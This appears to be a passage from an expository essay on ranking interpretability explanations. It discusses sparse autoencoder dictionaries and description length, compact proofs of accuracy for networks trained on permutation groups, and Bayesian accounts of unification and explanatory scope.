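Knowing how often each algorithm appears in networks of a given design would be more useful than knowing its length. If researchers could reliably tell Clock from Pizza, they could use those frequencies as a starting point for explaining a new network of the same design, without deciding which algorithm is simpler. The doubts about the Clock show that telling them apart is hard.

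### Explanations that are hard to vary

The physicist David Deutsch argued that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that changing its details spoils it. The Greek myth that blames winter on the goddess Demeter's grief is easy to vary, because a different goddess with a different grief would explain winter equally well. The tilt of the Earth's axis has no such substitute. Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn this into a formula:

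score = log(accuracy) − complexity

An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit improves its score. If we use logarithms to base 2 and measure complexity by description length, the score is the two-part total with a minus sign. Whether an explanation is hard to vary therefore depends on the same choices of description language and number of inputs. Suppose adding an exception to an explanation takes 30 bits and saves 0.01 bit of error per input. The edit worsens the score with fewer than 3,000 inputs and improves it with more.

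The A OR B network also shows that the formula must specify how to treat ties. On normal inputs, the circuit with only A and the circuit with only B have the same accuracy and length, so replacing A with B leaves the score unchanged. Both wrong circuits therefore count as hard to vary if a tie still counts as a maximum, but neither does if every variant must score worse. The stricter rule fits Deutsch's idea better. The correct circuit, with both units, gets the best score only when the data include enough interventions for its gain in accuracy to outweigh the added length.

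This criterion removes explanations that are easy to improve, but it may leave several that are very different from one another. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suspect that sparse autoencoder dictionaries are too easy to vary, because some entries may have little effect on what the model does and so act as free parameters.

### Sparse circuits and sparse dictionaries

Researchers mostly measure simplicity by counting parts. Méloux and colleagues do not find this count decisive, and ask whether anyone should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it has one more unit.

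The 24 readings listed for one XOR circuit all cover the same five units, so counting parts leaves them tied. Formula length separates some of them. One reading's formula mentions the inputs four times, and another's mentions them eight times. But according to the shorter formula, the output unit ignores one of the two units that feed it. A researcher could test this by forcing that unit to another value, and the result would be better evidence than the formula's length.

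Sparse autoencoders make counting parts into a training goal. For each activation, an encoder calculates how strongly to use each dictionary entry, and a decoder adds up the entries in those proportions. Training minimises:

reconstruction error + (λ × penalty for using many entries)

The researcher sets both λ and the size of the dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compares eight dictionaries for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an older language model from OpenAI. The smallest had 768 entries and the largest 98,304. As the dictionaries grew, the reconstruction error fell from 2.72 to 1.14, while the number of entries in use at a time stayed between about 35 and 44. Someone who ranked the dictionaries by sparsity and accuracy would therefore usually choose the largest.

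The larger dictionaries did contain new information. Of the 1,536 entries in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure". But larger dictionaries also merged entries. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six entries, one for each colour and shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger dictionary might have nine, one for each combination, and use a single entry. The larger dictionary is sparser but no longer separates colour from shape.

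Leask and colleagues looked for merged entries in a real dictionary by training a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 entries of one of the GPT-2 dictionaries. It broke the entry for Einstein into pieces such as scientists, famous people and Germany. Across the whole dictionary, such pieces accounted for only about 55 per cent of the variation among the entries, so many entries may not divide neatly. Still, the results are good evidence against the idea that a big enough dictionary would contain the model's basic units. Leask and colleagues call the choice of dictionary size subjective and advise choosing it to suit the task.

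Even with the size fixed, the dictionary depends on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of dictionaries on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched each entry with one in the other dictionary and counted it as shared if the two were similar enough in both the encoder and the decoder. The dictionaries shared 42 per cent of their 32,000 entries for a small Pythia model, and 30 per cent of 131,000 for the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3. When they trained nine dictionaries for the Pythia model, about 35 per cent of the entries in a typical one appeared in none of the others.

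Some of these differences come from the training method. An older type of sparse autoencoder gave more consistent dictionaries than the newer type that Paulo and Belrose mostly used, and longer training also improved consistency. But larger dictionaries overlapped less, and some of the entries that appeared in only one dictionary had clear interpretations. Two dictionaries of the same size and sparsity can differ in most entries, and counting their parts gives no reason to prefer either.

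A count of parts can also favour a dictionary known to be wrong. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes a toy model whose true features the researchers knew, so they could build the correct dictionary by hand. When they allowed fewer active entries than the toy model used, trained dictionaries that mixed features together had lower reconstruction error than the correct one, so a researcher comparing them at that sparsity would have rejected the correct dictionary.

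### Counting bits instead of active entries

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose replacing sparsity with description length. Their two-part code consists of the decoder, sent once, and the active entries for each activation, sent every time. A rough upper limit on the cost per activation is:

bits = active entries × (bits per number + log₂ of the dictionary size)

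The logarithm is the number of bits needed to identify an active entry. For a published GPT-2 dictionary with 25,000 entries, 65 of them active at a time, and 7 bits per number, the total is 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 raw activations at 7 bits each takes 5,376 bits, although the comparison is slightly unfair because the dictionary loses some information.

Ayonrinde and colleagues also consider an extreme dictionary with one entry for every possible text of 128 tokens (words or pieces of words). It is as sparse as possible, since only one entry is ever active. They give its description length as 13,993 bits, but this seems to be a slip, because they multiply 7 by the logarithm where their formula adds them. Adding gives about 2,006 bits, which is still longer than the 1,405 bits but shorter than for the raw activations. The main reason to reject this dictionary is that its decoder would need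 more entries than anyone could store.

Their main argument concerns two features, A and B, that can occur together. A dictionary can have an entry for each, or it can have separate entries for "only A", "only B" and "both". The three-entry version always uses fewer entries per input on average, so sparsity favours it. Which version has the shorter description length depends on how often the features occur together. If each occurs half the time and they are independent, the two-entry version takes 2 bits and the three-entry version about 2.4. If each still occurs half the time but they occur together 45 per cent of the time, the two-entry version still takes 2 bits and the three-entry version only about 1.6. It seems reasonable for a pair that nearly always occurs together to have its own entry, so description length is an improvement on sparsity here.

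But description length depends on the code. In the example of colours and shapes, with 7 bits per number, the rough formula gives 19.2 bits per input for the six-entry dictionary and 10.2 for the nine-entry one. The three extra entries take 18,432 bits if each is a list of 768 numbers of 8 bits, so the larger dictionary gives a shorter total description after about 2,000 inputs. A more efficient code could use the fact that every object has exactly one colour and one shape. If the nine combinations are equally common and only the combination matters, each input takes log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, with either dictionary. The smaller dictionary then always gives the shorter total because its decoder is shorter.

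Ayonrinde and colleagues tested their proposal on images of handwritten digits. They trained autoencoders of many sizes, kept those with the same reconstruction error, and chose the one with the shortest description. Its dictionary entries looked like pen strokes. Entries in the sparser, wider dictionaries looked like whole digits, and those in the denser ones looked like small fragments. This is encouraging, but digits are a far easier case than language. The researcher also has to choose how much error to tolerate before comparing description lengths.

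In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that description length solved the problems of unwanted splitting and dictionary size and ensured a unique explanation. The uniqueness claim seems too strong. Two dictionaries trained from different random weights could have nearly the same description length, and the digit experiment gives no reason to think they would contain the same entries.

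*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) uses description length to compare two kinds of dictionary for DINOv3, a large image model: ordinary dictionaries and ones whose entries are grouped into blocks. All the entries in a block can be active together, so a block can represent something with several dimensions, like the circle on which language models place the days of the week. Reconstruction improved with larger dictionaries, more active blocks and larger blocks, so ranking by accuracy alone would always have favoured the largest value of all three.

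Blocks save bits because the code names each block rather than every entry in it. Choosing 8 blocks out of 1,000 takes about 64 bits, while choosing 32 entries out of 4,000 takes about 265. But larger blocks require more numbers, which adds bits. Blocks of two to four entries gave the shortest descriptions, and blocks took fewer bits than single entries at every dictionary size and level of sparsity tested. On artificial data with known parts, the block dictionaries recovered between 93 and 97 per cent of the variation in each part, and an ordinary one recovered about 53 per cent. This test suited blocks, though, because the researchers had built the data as sums of parts with one or more dimensions.

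The study also bases the tolerated error on what the activations will be used for. The researchers made DINOv3's activations gradually coarser and measured how well simple classifiers could still use them. Recognising objects and marking their outlines hardly suffered as long as the activations kept about 80 per cent of their variation, but judging depth required about 90 per cent, so someone who cares about depth should allow less error than someone who only wants to recognise objects. The choice made little difference here, because blocks gave shorter descriptions at both levels.

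## Ranking by proof: three accounts of the same group-multiplication networks

Someone who understands how a network gets its answers should be able to prove that most of them are right without running the network on every input. If the proof uses an explanation as a shortcut, researchers call it a compact proof. The time needed to check the proof is another measure of simplicity. Checking it also tests whether the explanation is true of the network, which counting parts or bits does not.

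Wu and colleagues applied this method to networks that combine permutations. Chughtai and colleagues had explained these networks with matrices, and Stander and colleagues had explained them with cosets. Wu and colleagues proposed a third explanation, the only one of the three that gave them a useful guarantee.

### The task

A permutation of three cards is a rule for rearranging the cards in positions 1, 2 and 3. There are six such rules, and following one and then another always has the same effect as one of the six. Combining permutations this way is a kind of multiplication, and the six permutations together with this multiplication form a group.

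For example, suppose y swaps the cards in positions 1 and 2, and x swaps those in positions 2 and 3. If we do y and then x, the card in position 1 goes to 2 and then to 3. The card in position 2 goes to 1 and stays there, and the card in position 3 stays put and then goes to 2. We can write the result as (3, 1, 2), which lists the final positions of the cards that started in positions 1, 2 and 3.

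Five cards have 120 permutations, which form the group S5. The network receives two of them, x and y, and scores all 120 as possible answers. It has one internal layer of 128 units. Each unit adds a number that depends on x to a number that depends on y, and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. A candidate's score is a weighted sum of these outputs plus a fixed number called a bias. The three accounts differ on what the units are doing.

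### Matrices, cosets and permuted vectors

A representation assigns a matrix ρ(x) to each permutation x, so that multiplying the matrices of two permutations gives the matrix of their combination. For three cards, one can use a 3 × 3 grid with a 1 in column i and row j if the card in position i moves to position j, and 0 elsewhere. According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network looks up the matrices of x and y, multiplies them in its units and scores each candidate z as follows:

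score(z) = trace of ρ(x) ρ(y) ρ(z⁻¹)

Here z⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes z, and the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If z is the right answer, undoing it returns every card to its starting place, and the trace is as large as possible. With the 3 × 3 grids, the trace is the number of cards that z sends to the right place.

The networks use smaller matrices called irreducible representations, which are the building blocks of all the others. The most common for five cards are the "standard" one, with 4 × 4 matrices, and the "sign", a single number that is +1 if the permutation takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number.

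The cosets that matter most in the account by Stander and colleagues are families such as "all permutations that send the card in position 1 to position 3". A unit tests whether the answer belongs to one of these families. One of its numbers depends on where y sends the card from position 1, and the other depends on which position x empties into position 3. If these are the same position, the combination sends 1 to 3, and the numbers cancel:

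left(x) + right(y) = 0 exactly when the answer is in the family

Otherwise the unit can become active and raise the scores of candidates outside the family. A negative sum also gives an output of zero, so the network needs other units with the signs reversed. Five cards give 25 of these families. Each permutation belongs to five of them, which together identify it.

Wu and colleagues start from the fact that a representation's matrices can also move vectors around. For some small sets of vectors, every matrix in the representation only reorders the set. The standard representation of S5 has such a set of five evenly spaced vectors, one for each card position. In their account, a circuit has a unit for each pair of vectors b and b′ from the set, and all its units share one further vector a:

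unit(b, b′) = max(0, b · ρ(x)a − a · ρ(y)b′)

score(z) = −sum over all pairs of (b · ρ(z)b′) × unit(b, b′)

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. (The sign has only two values, so the network handles it with a simpler circuit.)

For three cards, the formula becomes easy to follow by hand. The vector a amounts to giving each position a number, say 1, 2 and 3. The unit for "i to j" takes the number of the position that x empties into j and subtracts the number of the position where y puts card i. If the result is positive, it counts as a penalty against every candidate that sends i to j. In the example above, the six candidates compare as follows:

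| Candidate | Cards sent to the right place | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 2), the right answer | 3 | 0 |
| (1, 3, 2) | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 1, 3) | 1 | 1 |
| (3, 2, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 2, 3) | 0 | 2 |
| (2, 3, 1) | 0 | 2 |

The matrix account predicts scores that follow the middle column, and the permuted-vector account predicts scores that follow the last column, so they disagree about (3, 2, 1). The right answer never has a penalty, because x always picks up each card where y left it. Every pair of inputs gives the same six penalties, because a candidate's penalty depends only on how it differs from the right answer. Wu and colleagues' proof depends on this property, which they call bi-equivariance.

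The accounts are more similar than they first appear. Each unit in the three-card circuit tests for membership in a coset. If we arrange the nine unit outputs in a grid, the grid equals ρ(x) times a fixed matrix times ρ(y). The circuit therefore multiplies matrices too, but the matrix account doesn't include the fixed matrix in the middle.

### Reinterpreting the evidence for matrices

Chughtai and colleagues had four kinds of evidence. The traces for the sign and standard representations accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variance in the network's scores. The input and output weights used essentially only 17 of 120 possible dimensions, the number needed for a 4 × 4 matrix and a single sign. The researchers could extract the matrix of the combined permutation from the activations. Removing the part of the activations that depended on the standard matrix of the answer raised the loss, the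 error measure that training reduces, from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than the 4.79 that uniform guessing would give.

Stander and colleagues accepted the correlation between scores and traces but explained it differently. The number of cards a candidate sends to the right place equals the number of "i to j" families it shares with the right answer, so a network that counts shared cosets would produce the same correlation. The ablations fit the coset explanation equally well. Stander and colleagues also saw the weights concentrate on a few representations, but attributed this to the weights being constant on cosets.

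Except for the sign representation, they found no matrix multiplication and could not find the table of matrices in the weights. They also had evidence for their own account, which the matrix account did not predict. For more than 99 per cent of units in their networks, grouping inputs by the cosets of some subgroup (a smaller group inside the full one) reduced the variation in the unit's values, and for most units almost no variation was left within a coset.

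Wu and colleagues found both patterns in all their networks, and argue that neither earlier account explains the pattern the other describes. A function that is constant on cosets usually mixes several representations, always including the trivial one, which assigns 1 to every permutation. Cosets alone therefore don't explain why each unit uses a single representation. Wu and colleagues prove that a unit's weights for one input are constant on cosets and use a single representation exactly when the weights come from a vector in a permuted set.

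Their account also explains a result that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. Two representations of S5 have 4 × 4 matrices, but networks learn the standard one much more often. The smallest permuted set for the standard one has five vectors, so a complete circuit needs 25 units, while the other needs ten vectors and 100 units. The largest representation would need 400 units, more than the network has, and Chughtai and colleagues never saw a network learn it. This supports the permuted-vector account, although some networks learned a representation that would need 144 units, so some circuits must be incomplete.

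### Why interventions had not settled it

Stander and colleagues tested the coset account by altering their networks in ways it predicted would help or harm performance, and all the results agreed with the predictions. Wu and colleagues then repeated the interventions on networks that add modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, this group has no useful cosets, so these networks cannot be using the coset algorithm.

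| Intervention | Accuracy on S5 | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the weights for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's numbers | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Use absolute values instead of setting negatives to zero | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise that averages +1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise that averages −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

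The sizes of the changes differ, partly because Wu and colleagues trained for less time, but every change goes in the same direction. The interventions were real tests of the coset account, since they could have refuted it, but they could not confirm it because networks with a different algorithm react in the same way.

The absolute-value test shows how this happens. Stander and colleagues thought it strange, given the matrix account, that using absolute values lowered the loss. But a unit's output is half its input plus half the input's absolute value, and in a permuted-vector circuit the half-input terms cancel when the network adds up a score. In the three-card example, the differences for any candidate sum to zero before the negatives are removed, so using absolute values exactly doubles every penalty. The right answer then wins by more, which lowers the loss.

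None of these interventions was an interchange intervention chosen because the accounts predicted different outcomes, and such a test might have done better. Wu and colleagues also point out that interventions do not measure how much an explanation simplifies the network.

### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) introduced the method on small transformers that output the largest of a few input numbers. Researchers write a program, called a verifier, that takes the network's weights and an explanation and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The bound must hold even if the explanation is false, so a bad explanation can only make the bound lower or the calculation slower.

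Gross and colleagues found that more complete explanations allowed shorter proofs, and that explanations could be graded for faithfulness by how closely the proven bound on accuracy matched the true accuracy. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that the method works for any causal explanation of a network, however researchers found it.

Running the network on every input is also a proof, and it gives the exact accuracy, but it uses no explanation and takes the longest. A verifier that always returns 0 per cent as its lower bound on accuracy is fast and correct, but the bound is useless. A good explanation should allow a proof that is faster than running every input and gives a bound above 0 per cent.

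For the permutation networks, the verifier of Wu and colleagues works in four steps:

1. It uses the explanation to build an idealised network that follows the proposed algorithm exactly.
2. It calculates the margin by which the right answer beats every other candidate in the idealised network.
3. It compares the weights of the two networks and calculates the most that their scores could differ.
4. It counts the input pairs for which the margin is larger than this possible difference. The real network must be right on those pairs, and their share of all pairs is the bound.

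In the three-card circuit, the right answer has a penalty of 0 and the next best candidate has a penalty of 1. If each of the real network's scores is less than half a point from the ideal one, the right answer still wins.

The explanation saves time because symmetry gives every pair of inputs the same margin in the idealised circuit, so the verifier has to run the circuit on only one pair instead of 14,400. The time for the full check grows with the cube of the number of permutations, while the verifier's time grows with the square.

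### The results

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5, all of which turned out to be perfectly accurate, and applied three verifiers:

| Verifier | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input pair | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Cosets | 0% | not given |
| Permuted vectors | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The average bound was 50.4 per cent, but the bound was close to 100 per cent for about half the networks and 0 for most of the rest. The researchers examined the weights and found two ways in which networks departed from their account. In some, the units of a circuit did not share one vector a, and in others, units were missing for some of the pairs of vectors. The 55 networks with neither fault had an average bound of 91.7 per cent. That accounts for the whole overall average, so the other 45 must have had bounds near 0.

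A network with one of these faults can still work. In the three-card example, suppose each unit used its own numbers for the positions. The right answer would still have no penalty, but the penalties for wrong answers would vary between input pairs, so checking one pair would no longer be enough. The network would be as accurate as before, but the shortcut would fail because the explanation was wrong about the network. Wu and colleagues reasonably count the failed proofs as a success for the method, since they led the team to networks it didn't understand.

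The coset account scored 0 on every network because it leaves too much unspecified, and the verifier has to assume the worst case for whatever is unspecified. Many choices of left and right numbers cancel on the correct family, but some of them would also nearly cancel elsewhere and ruin the network. The account requires only that the output weights be lower inside the family than outside, and it leaves out the bias. Wu and colleagues trained new networks without a bias to try to make the comparison fair, but the bound was still 0.

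They report no verifier for the matrix account. That account describes what the units' non-linear step achieves but not how, so there is no obvious way to build an idealised network from it. The ranking is therefore well supported for permuted vectors against cosets, but relies on a looser argument for permuted vectors against matrices.

### What a high or low bound is worth

A tight bound that is quick to calculate is strong evidence for an explanation. The bound has to hold for a specific network on every input, and this verifier obtains it by comparing weights, so an algorithm that only gives the same outputs would not be enough. But the bound doesn't distinguish between two descriptions of the same idealised network. The three-card circuit, for example, can be described as a set of coset tests or as a matrix product with a fixed matrix in the middle, and both descriptions would lead to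 the same verifier and the same bound.

A poor bound is much weaker evidence, because it depends on how skilfully the verifier was written. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their coset verifier may give a looser bound than necessary, and that turning an informal explanation into a bound is an informal step. The coset account also includes true observations about all the networks, which a score of 0 does not reflect. Wu and colleagues therefore see proofs and interventions as complementary, with proofs better at confirming an explanation and interventions better at refuting one.

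### Choices that remain

Ranking explanations by proof requires someone to choose which property to prove. Wu and colleagues chose accuracy, which ignores how confident the network is. When they tried to adapt their method to bound the loss for the same explanation and networks, neither of two techniques gave a meaningful bound. They attributed this to having built the techniques for accuracy. Ranking by guarantees about loss would have done little to separate these two explanations.

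Writing the verifier involves further choices. For the coset account, the researchers assigned each unit the largest subgroup whose cosets left less than 1 per cent of the unit's variation unexplained. For permuted vectors, they assigned a unit to a representation only if the representation explained at least 95 per cent of the unit's variation. They then sorted the vectors into clusters. They describe this step as fragile, so they ran the process several times and kept the version with the best bound. This is legitimate because every bound is valid, but an explanation that gets more attempts has an advantage. The 0.75 seconds also excludes the time spent finding the explanation.

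The remaining choice is how much tightness to give up for speed. For a network this small, most people would wait 2.20 seconds for the exact answer. If the times followed the growth rates exactly and the number of units stayed the same, checking every input to a network for six cards would take about eight minutes, and the permuted-vector verifier would take 27 seconds. Nobody could run every input through a language model. So the value of a fast, loose bound depends on the size of the network and on what someone wants to know about it. A report can give the bound and the running time separately, so that readers don't have to accept the researcher's weighting of the two.

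### Larger networks

These demonstrations all use small networks. Wu and colleagues also obtained useful bounds for networks trained on the 24 permutations of four cards and on the 60 even permutations of five cards, but their account failed to fit 48 per cent of the first set of networks and 78 per cent of the second. They cite work by Yip, Agrawal and Gross that bounds the error of part of a network for modular addition.

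Gross and colleagues studied transformers with a single layer and left larger ones to future work. They identified the main obstacle as what they call compounding structureless errors. A network differs from any tidy explanation in many small ways that follow no pattern. These differences may mostly cancel in practice, but a verifier has to assume that they all push towards the wrong answer, and the assumed error grows with each step. They suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with estimates of typical behaviour. That might make the method practical for bigger networks, but the result would no longer be a guarantee, and researchers would have to decide how much confidence in the estimate is enough.

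### What theory predicts that networks learn

Another way to choose between the accounts is to work out mathematically what training should produce. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed a similar network for any finite group. They prove that, starting from random weights, each unit almost certainly settles on a single irreducible representation or a mirror-image pair. The matrices describing the unit's weights also take the simplest possible form, in which two vectors determine the whole matrix.

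This agrees well with Wu and colleagues' measurements. It gives their formula b · ρ(x)a for a unit's response to one input, and the output weights align with the input weights, as they observed. It also counts against the idea that the use of single representations is only a by-product of cosets, since cosets don't appear in the proof.

To simplify the problem, the proof assumes that the units square their inputs instead of setting negative values to zero, that training uses every input pair, and that the scores stay small while the units converge to their representations. He and colleagues prove that the finished network gets every answer right only for groups in which order doesn't matter, such as addition modulo 53. For other groups, including S5, they rely on experiments.

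The theorem is also about single units. It doesn't require the vectors of different units to form a small permuted set or to share the vector a, which are the features that made the fast proof possible. The evidence for those features is still the measurements on trained networks, where they held in 55 out of 100.

The theory and the earlier experiments also differ about which representations are common. He and colleagues found that very wide networks trained on the permutations of four cards learned representations with larger matrices more often, because random starting weights give those a head start. Chughtai and colleagues had mostly seen small ones in networks trained on S5, the permutations of five cards. Their limit of 128 units may explain this, since large representations need large circuits, but the two studies also used different units and training methods. Anyone using the frequency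 of each algorithm as a starting point for explaining a new network would have to match all of these details.

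## Ranking by explanatory scope and fruitfulness

A compact proof concerns one network doing one task, but a language model does thousands of things. An explanation has wide scope if it explains many behaviours with the same parts. Kuhn also valued fruitfulness, a word people use in two senses. It can mean that an explanation predicts things nobody has observed yet, or that it helps someone carry out a task. An explanation can do well in one sense and badly in the other.

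### A score for tying findings together

Suppose a language model can complete a repeated name and continue a repeated list of numbers. Its developers train it further on new data, which might destroy either ability. One explanation is that both abilities depend on a single copying component, which has an even chance of surviving the training. The rival explanation is that each ability has its own component, and each component independently has an even chance of surviving. The developers then find that both abilities survived.

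Each finding has a probability of 0.5 under both explanations. The pair of findings has a probability of 0.5 under the shared-component explanation, because the abilities survive or fail together, but only 0.25 under the separate-components explanation.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi measure this difference with a formula from Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020), in *From Probability to Consilience*, who argue that many of the qualities people look for in explanations follow from the rules of probability:

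co-explanation = log₂ (probability of all the findings together ÷ product of their separate probabilities)

The probabilities assume that the explanation is true. The shared component scores log₂(0.5 ÷ 0.25), which is 1 bit, and the separate components score 0. If ten abilities had survived, the shared component would score 9 bits. The shared component scores higher than the separate components because it is a riskier explanation, which one ability surviving without the other would have refuted. Wojtowicz and DeDeo define unification as the expected co-explanation if the explanation is true, so researchers can calculate it before they see any data.

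Co-explanation can't rank explanations by itself. Consider a third explanation, on which the two abilities share a component that had only a 10 per cent chance of surviving. It has the highest co-explanation of the three, but it makes what happened less probable than either rival does. Wojtowicz and DeDeo avoid this problem by treating co-explanation as one part of a sum. The other part, descriptiveness, adds up the logarithms of the separate probabilities, and the total is the logarithm of the probability of all the findings:

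| Explanation | Descriptiveness | Co-explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared component | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| Separate components | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Shared component unlikely to survive | −6.6 | 3.3 | −3.3 |

The division between the two parts also depends on how we describe the findings. Wojtowicz and DeDeo give the example of a disease that links a patient's temperature to the oxygen in their blood. If doctors recorded the difference between the two measurements instead, the same explanation would become more descriptive and less co-explanatory, but the total would stay the same. We can do the same with the language model by recording that the name ability survived and that both abilities had the same fate. The shared component gives these findings probabilities of 0.5 and 1, and the separate components give them 0.5 each. Co-explanation is now 0 for both explanations, so the shared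 component's 1-bit advantage comes entirely from descriptiveness. Rewording the findings can therefore change a ranking by co-explanation but not a ranking by the total.

An explanation that predicts every finding with certainty also has a co-explanation of 0, because learning one finding can't tell you anything more about another. This matters for neural networks, which usually give the same output every time they run on the same input. A complete account of a network that adds modulo 59 predicts each answer with certainty, so its co-explanation is 0 even though it covers 3,481 sums with one rule. The score is informative only for explanations that leave some findings uncertain, such as "one component does both jobs" before anyone has worked out which component it is.

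### Whether scope deserves extra weight

The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in the 1980s that science explains by unifying, which means deriving many facts from a few patterns of argument. He required the patterns to be stringent, because a loose enough pattern fits anything. For example, "some part of the network moves the relevant information to where it is needed" fits almost everything a language model does, so applying it to a hundred tasks would be no achievement.

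Kitcher's account leaves open whether a unifying theory is more likely to be true or only more satisfying. Myrvold, in *A Bayesian Account of the Virtue of Unification* (2003), argues that unification can be evidence of truth, and uses the planets as an example. Seen from Earth, Mars sometimes stops and moves backwards for a while. In Ptolemy's system, it does so because it travels on a small circle whose centre moves along a larger circle around the Earth, and in the most basic version of the system astronomers can set the speed of the small circle to whatever fits. In Copernicus's system, Mars appears to go backwards when the Earth overtakes it. Since Mars takes 1.88 years to go round the sun and the Earth takes one, the time between these episodes has to be:

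1 ÷ (1 − 1/1.88) = 2.14 years

This is the interval astronomers observe. If Copernicus is right, either number tells us the other, whereas on the basic Ptolemaic system they have nothing to do with each other. Myrvold proves that such links are part of the ordinary support that evidence gives a theory:

support from both findings = support from the first + support from the second + unification

Support here is the logarithm of the factor by which evidence raises a theory's probability, and unification is how much more informative the findings are about each other if the theory is true. The result holds whatever probabilities someone starts with, so a person who found a moving Earth very improbable could still prefer Ptolemy, but should agree that the link counts in favour of Copernicus.

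Giving scope extra weight on top of this therefore counts the same evidence twice. In the language model example, the shared component is ahead by 1 bit, which makes it twice as probable as separate components if both started out equal. Adding another bit as a reward for scope makes it four times as probable without any new evidence. This mistake is easy to make with Ayonrinde and Jaburi's list of virtues, which has separate entries for accuracy, descriptiveness and co-explanation. They do state that the virtues are not all independent, and their formulas show how these three are related. But a researcher who scored an explanation on each and added up the logarithms would count every finding twice. Wojtowicz and DeDeo think that people who overrate co-explanation are prone to overgeneralising, and that this is part of the appeal of conspiracy theories, which connect everything through an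 elaborate hidden plot.

The philosopher Marc Lange objected that tracing several facts to a common origin deserves more credit than merely linking them. Myrvold (2016), in *On the Evidential Import of Unification*, replied with an example in which two lists of ten coin flips are identical. The lists might report the same ten flips, flips of two different coins, or flips of two different coins that happened to match. Identical lists are 1,024 times more probable under the first and third hypotheses than under the second. But the third hypothesis was initially 1,024 times less probable than the second, because a match was so unlikely, so it ends up no more probable than the second. The common-origin hypothesis does better because its initial probability was not reduced in this way, and Myrvold finds no reason to give it further credit.

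For neural networks, the handicap may be much smaller. Training often produces duplicate parts, such as the units in Méloux and colleagues' XOR network that tracked the same thing, so two components that behave alike need not be an improbable coincidence. A researcher who relied on scope alone could easily mistake two similar components for one, so it is better to disable one component and see whether both abilities get worse.

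Castellani, Dardashti and Dawid (2025) argue in *Unification and Surprise* that Myrvold's view of what counts as evidence is too narrow. Malcolm Forster, in *Discussion: Unification and Predictive Accuracy*, suggests that the virtue of unified theories is better understood as predictive. Myrvold allows that a theory tracing phenomena to a common origin may be more worth developing, because it would give deeper understanding if true, but this is not a reason to believe the theory.

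### Evidence that models reuse their parts

An explanation can have wide scope only if networks use the same parts for different tasks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi criticize most circuits research for studying one task at a time and giving no preference to explanations of related tasks that share components. They rate sparse autoencoders slightly better because one dictionary has to account for every activation in a layer. Their example of reuse is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what came after it. Language models appear to use induction heads in many tasks.

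Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick tested the idea in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2024) by comparing the circuit that a GPT-2 model uses for indirect object identification with the one it uses for questions about the colours of listed objects. The two circuits shared about 78 per cent of their attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between words). The model answered only 49.6 per cent of the colour questions correctly, but accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent when the researchers adjusted four heads to make the colour circuit work more like the indirect object circuit.

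The repair is better evidence of a shared method than the overlap is. Some components may take part in almost every task, which would make any two circuits look related, and the searches for circuits are noisy, as the copying circuits in the Pythia models showed. By contrast, if the two tasks share a method, changing particular heads should help, and it did.

More recent work has looked for shared variables rather than shared components. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler–Gap Constructions* (2025), Sasha Boguraev, Christopher Potts and Kyle Mahowald studied sentences in which a phrase appears away from its usual place, as in "which cake did Ana eat?" and "the cake that Ana ate". Using interchange interventions with a learned alignment map, they found that language models process several such constructions in similar ways. The similarity varied with how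 common the construction was, the type of phrase and the surrounding words. The explanation that one variable handles all these constructions therefore seems partly right, and researchers can measure how far it applies.

### Predicting new observations

Fruitfulness in the first sense is an explanation's accuracy on data its developers didn't have when they devised it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish new data of the same kind as the old from data that people seek out to try to refute the explanation. Either way, someone has to decide which new data to include, just as someone has to decide which alignment maps to include.

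Suppose explanation A correctly predicts 98 per cent of a model's answers on new sentences of the type its author studied, and 60 per cent on other types, while explanation B predicts 90 per cent and 85 per cent. A ranks higher only if other types make up less than about 24 per cent of the test. A researcher who expects the model to be used on many types of text should therefore choose B, while one who studies only the original type should choose A.

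Results on new inputs are often disappointing, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) collects examples. Researchers have edited facts stored in a model, but the old fact returned when the question was rephrased. Circuits that controlled a behaviour on one set of prompts have proved brittle on others, and probes have failed when the inputs changed.

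*Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, published by Google DeepMind's interpretability team in March 2025, compared ways of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. A linear probe on the raw activations did almost perfectly on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. A probe on a single entry from the autoencoder's dictionary could not even fit the training data. Probes on around twenty entries fitted it and worked on similar prompts, but did clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Linear probes trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations also did worse on unfamiliar prompts, which suggests that the dictionary had lost relevant information.

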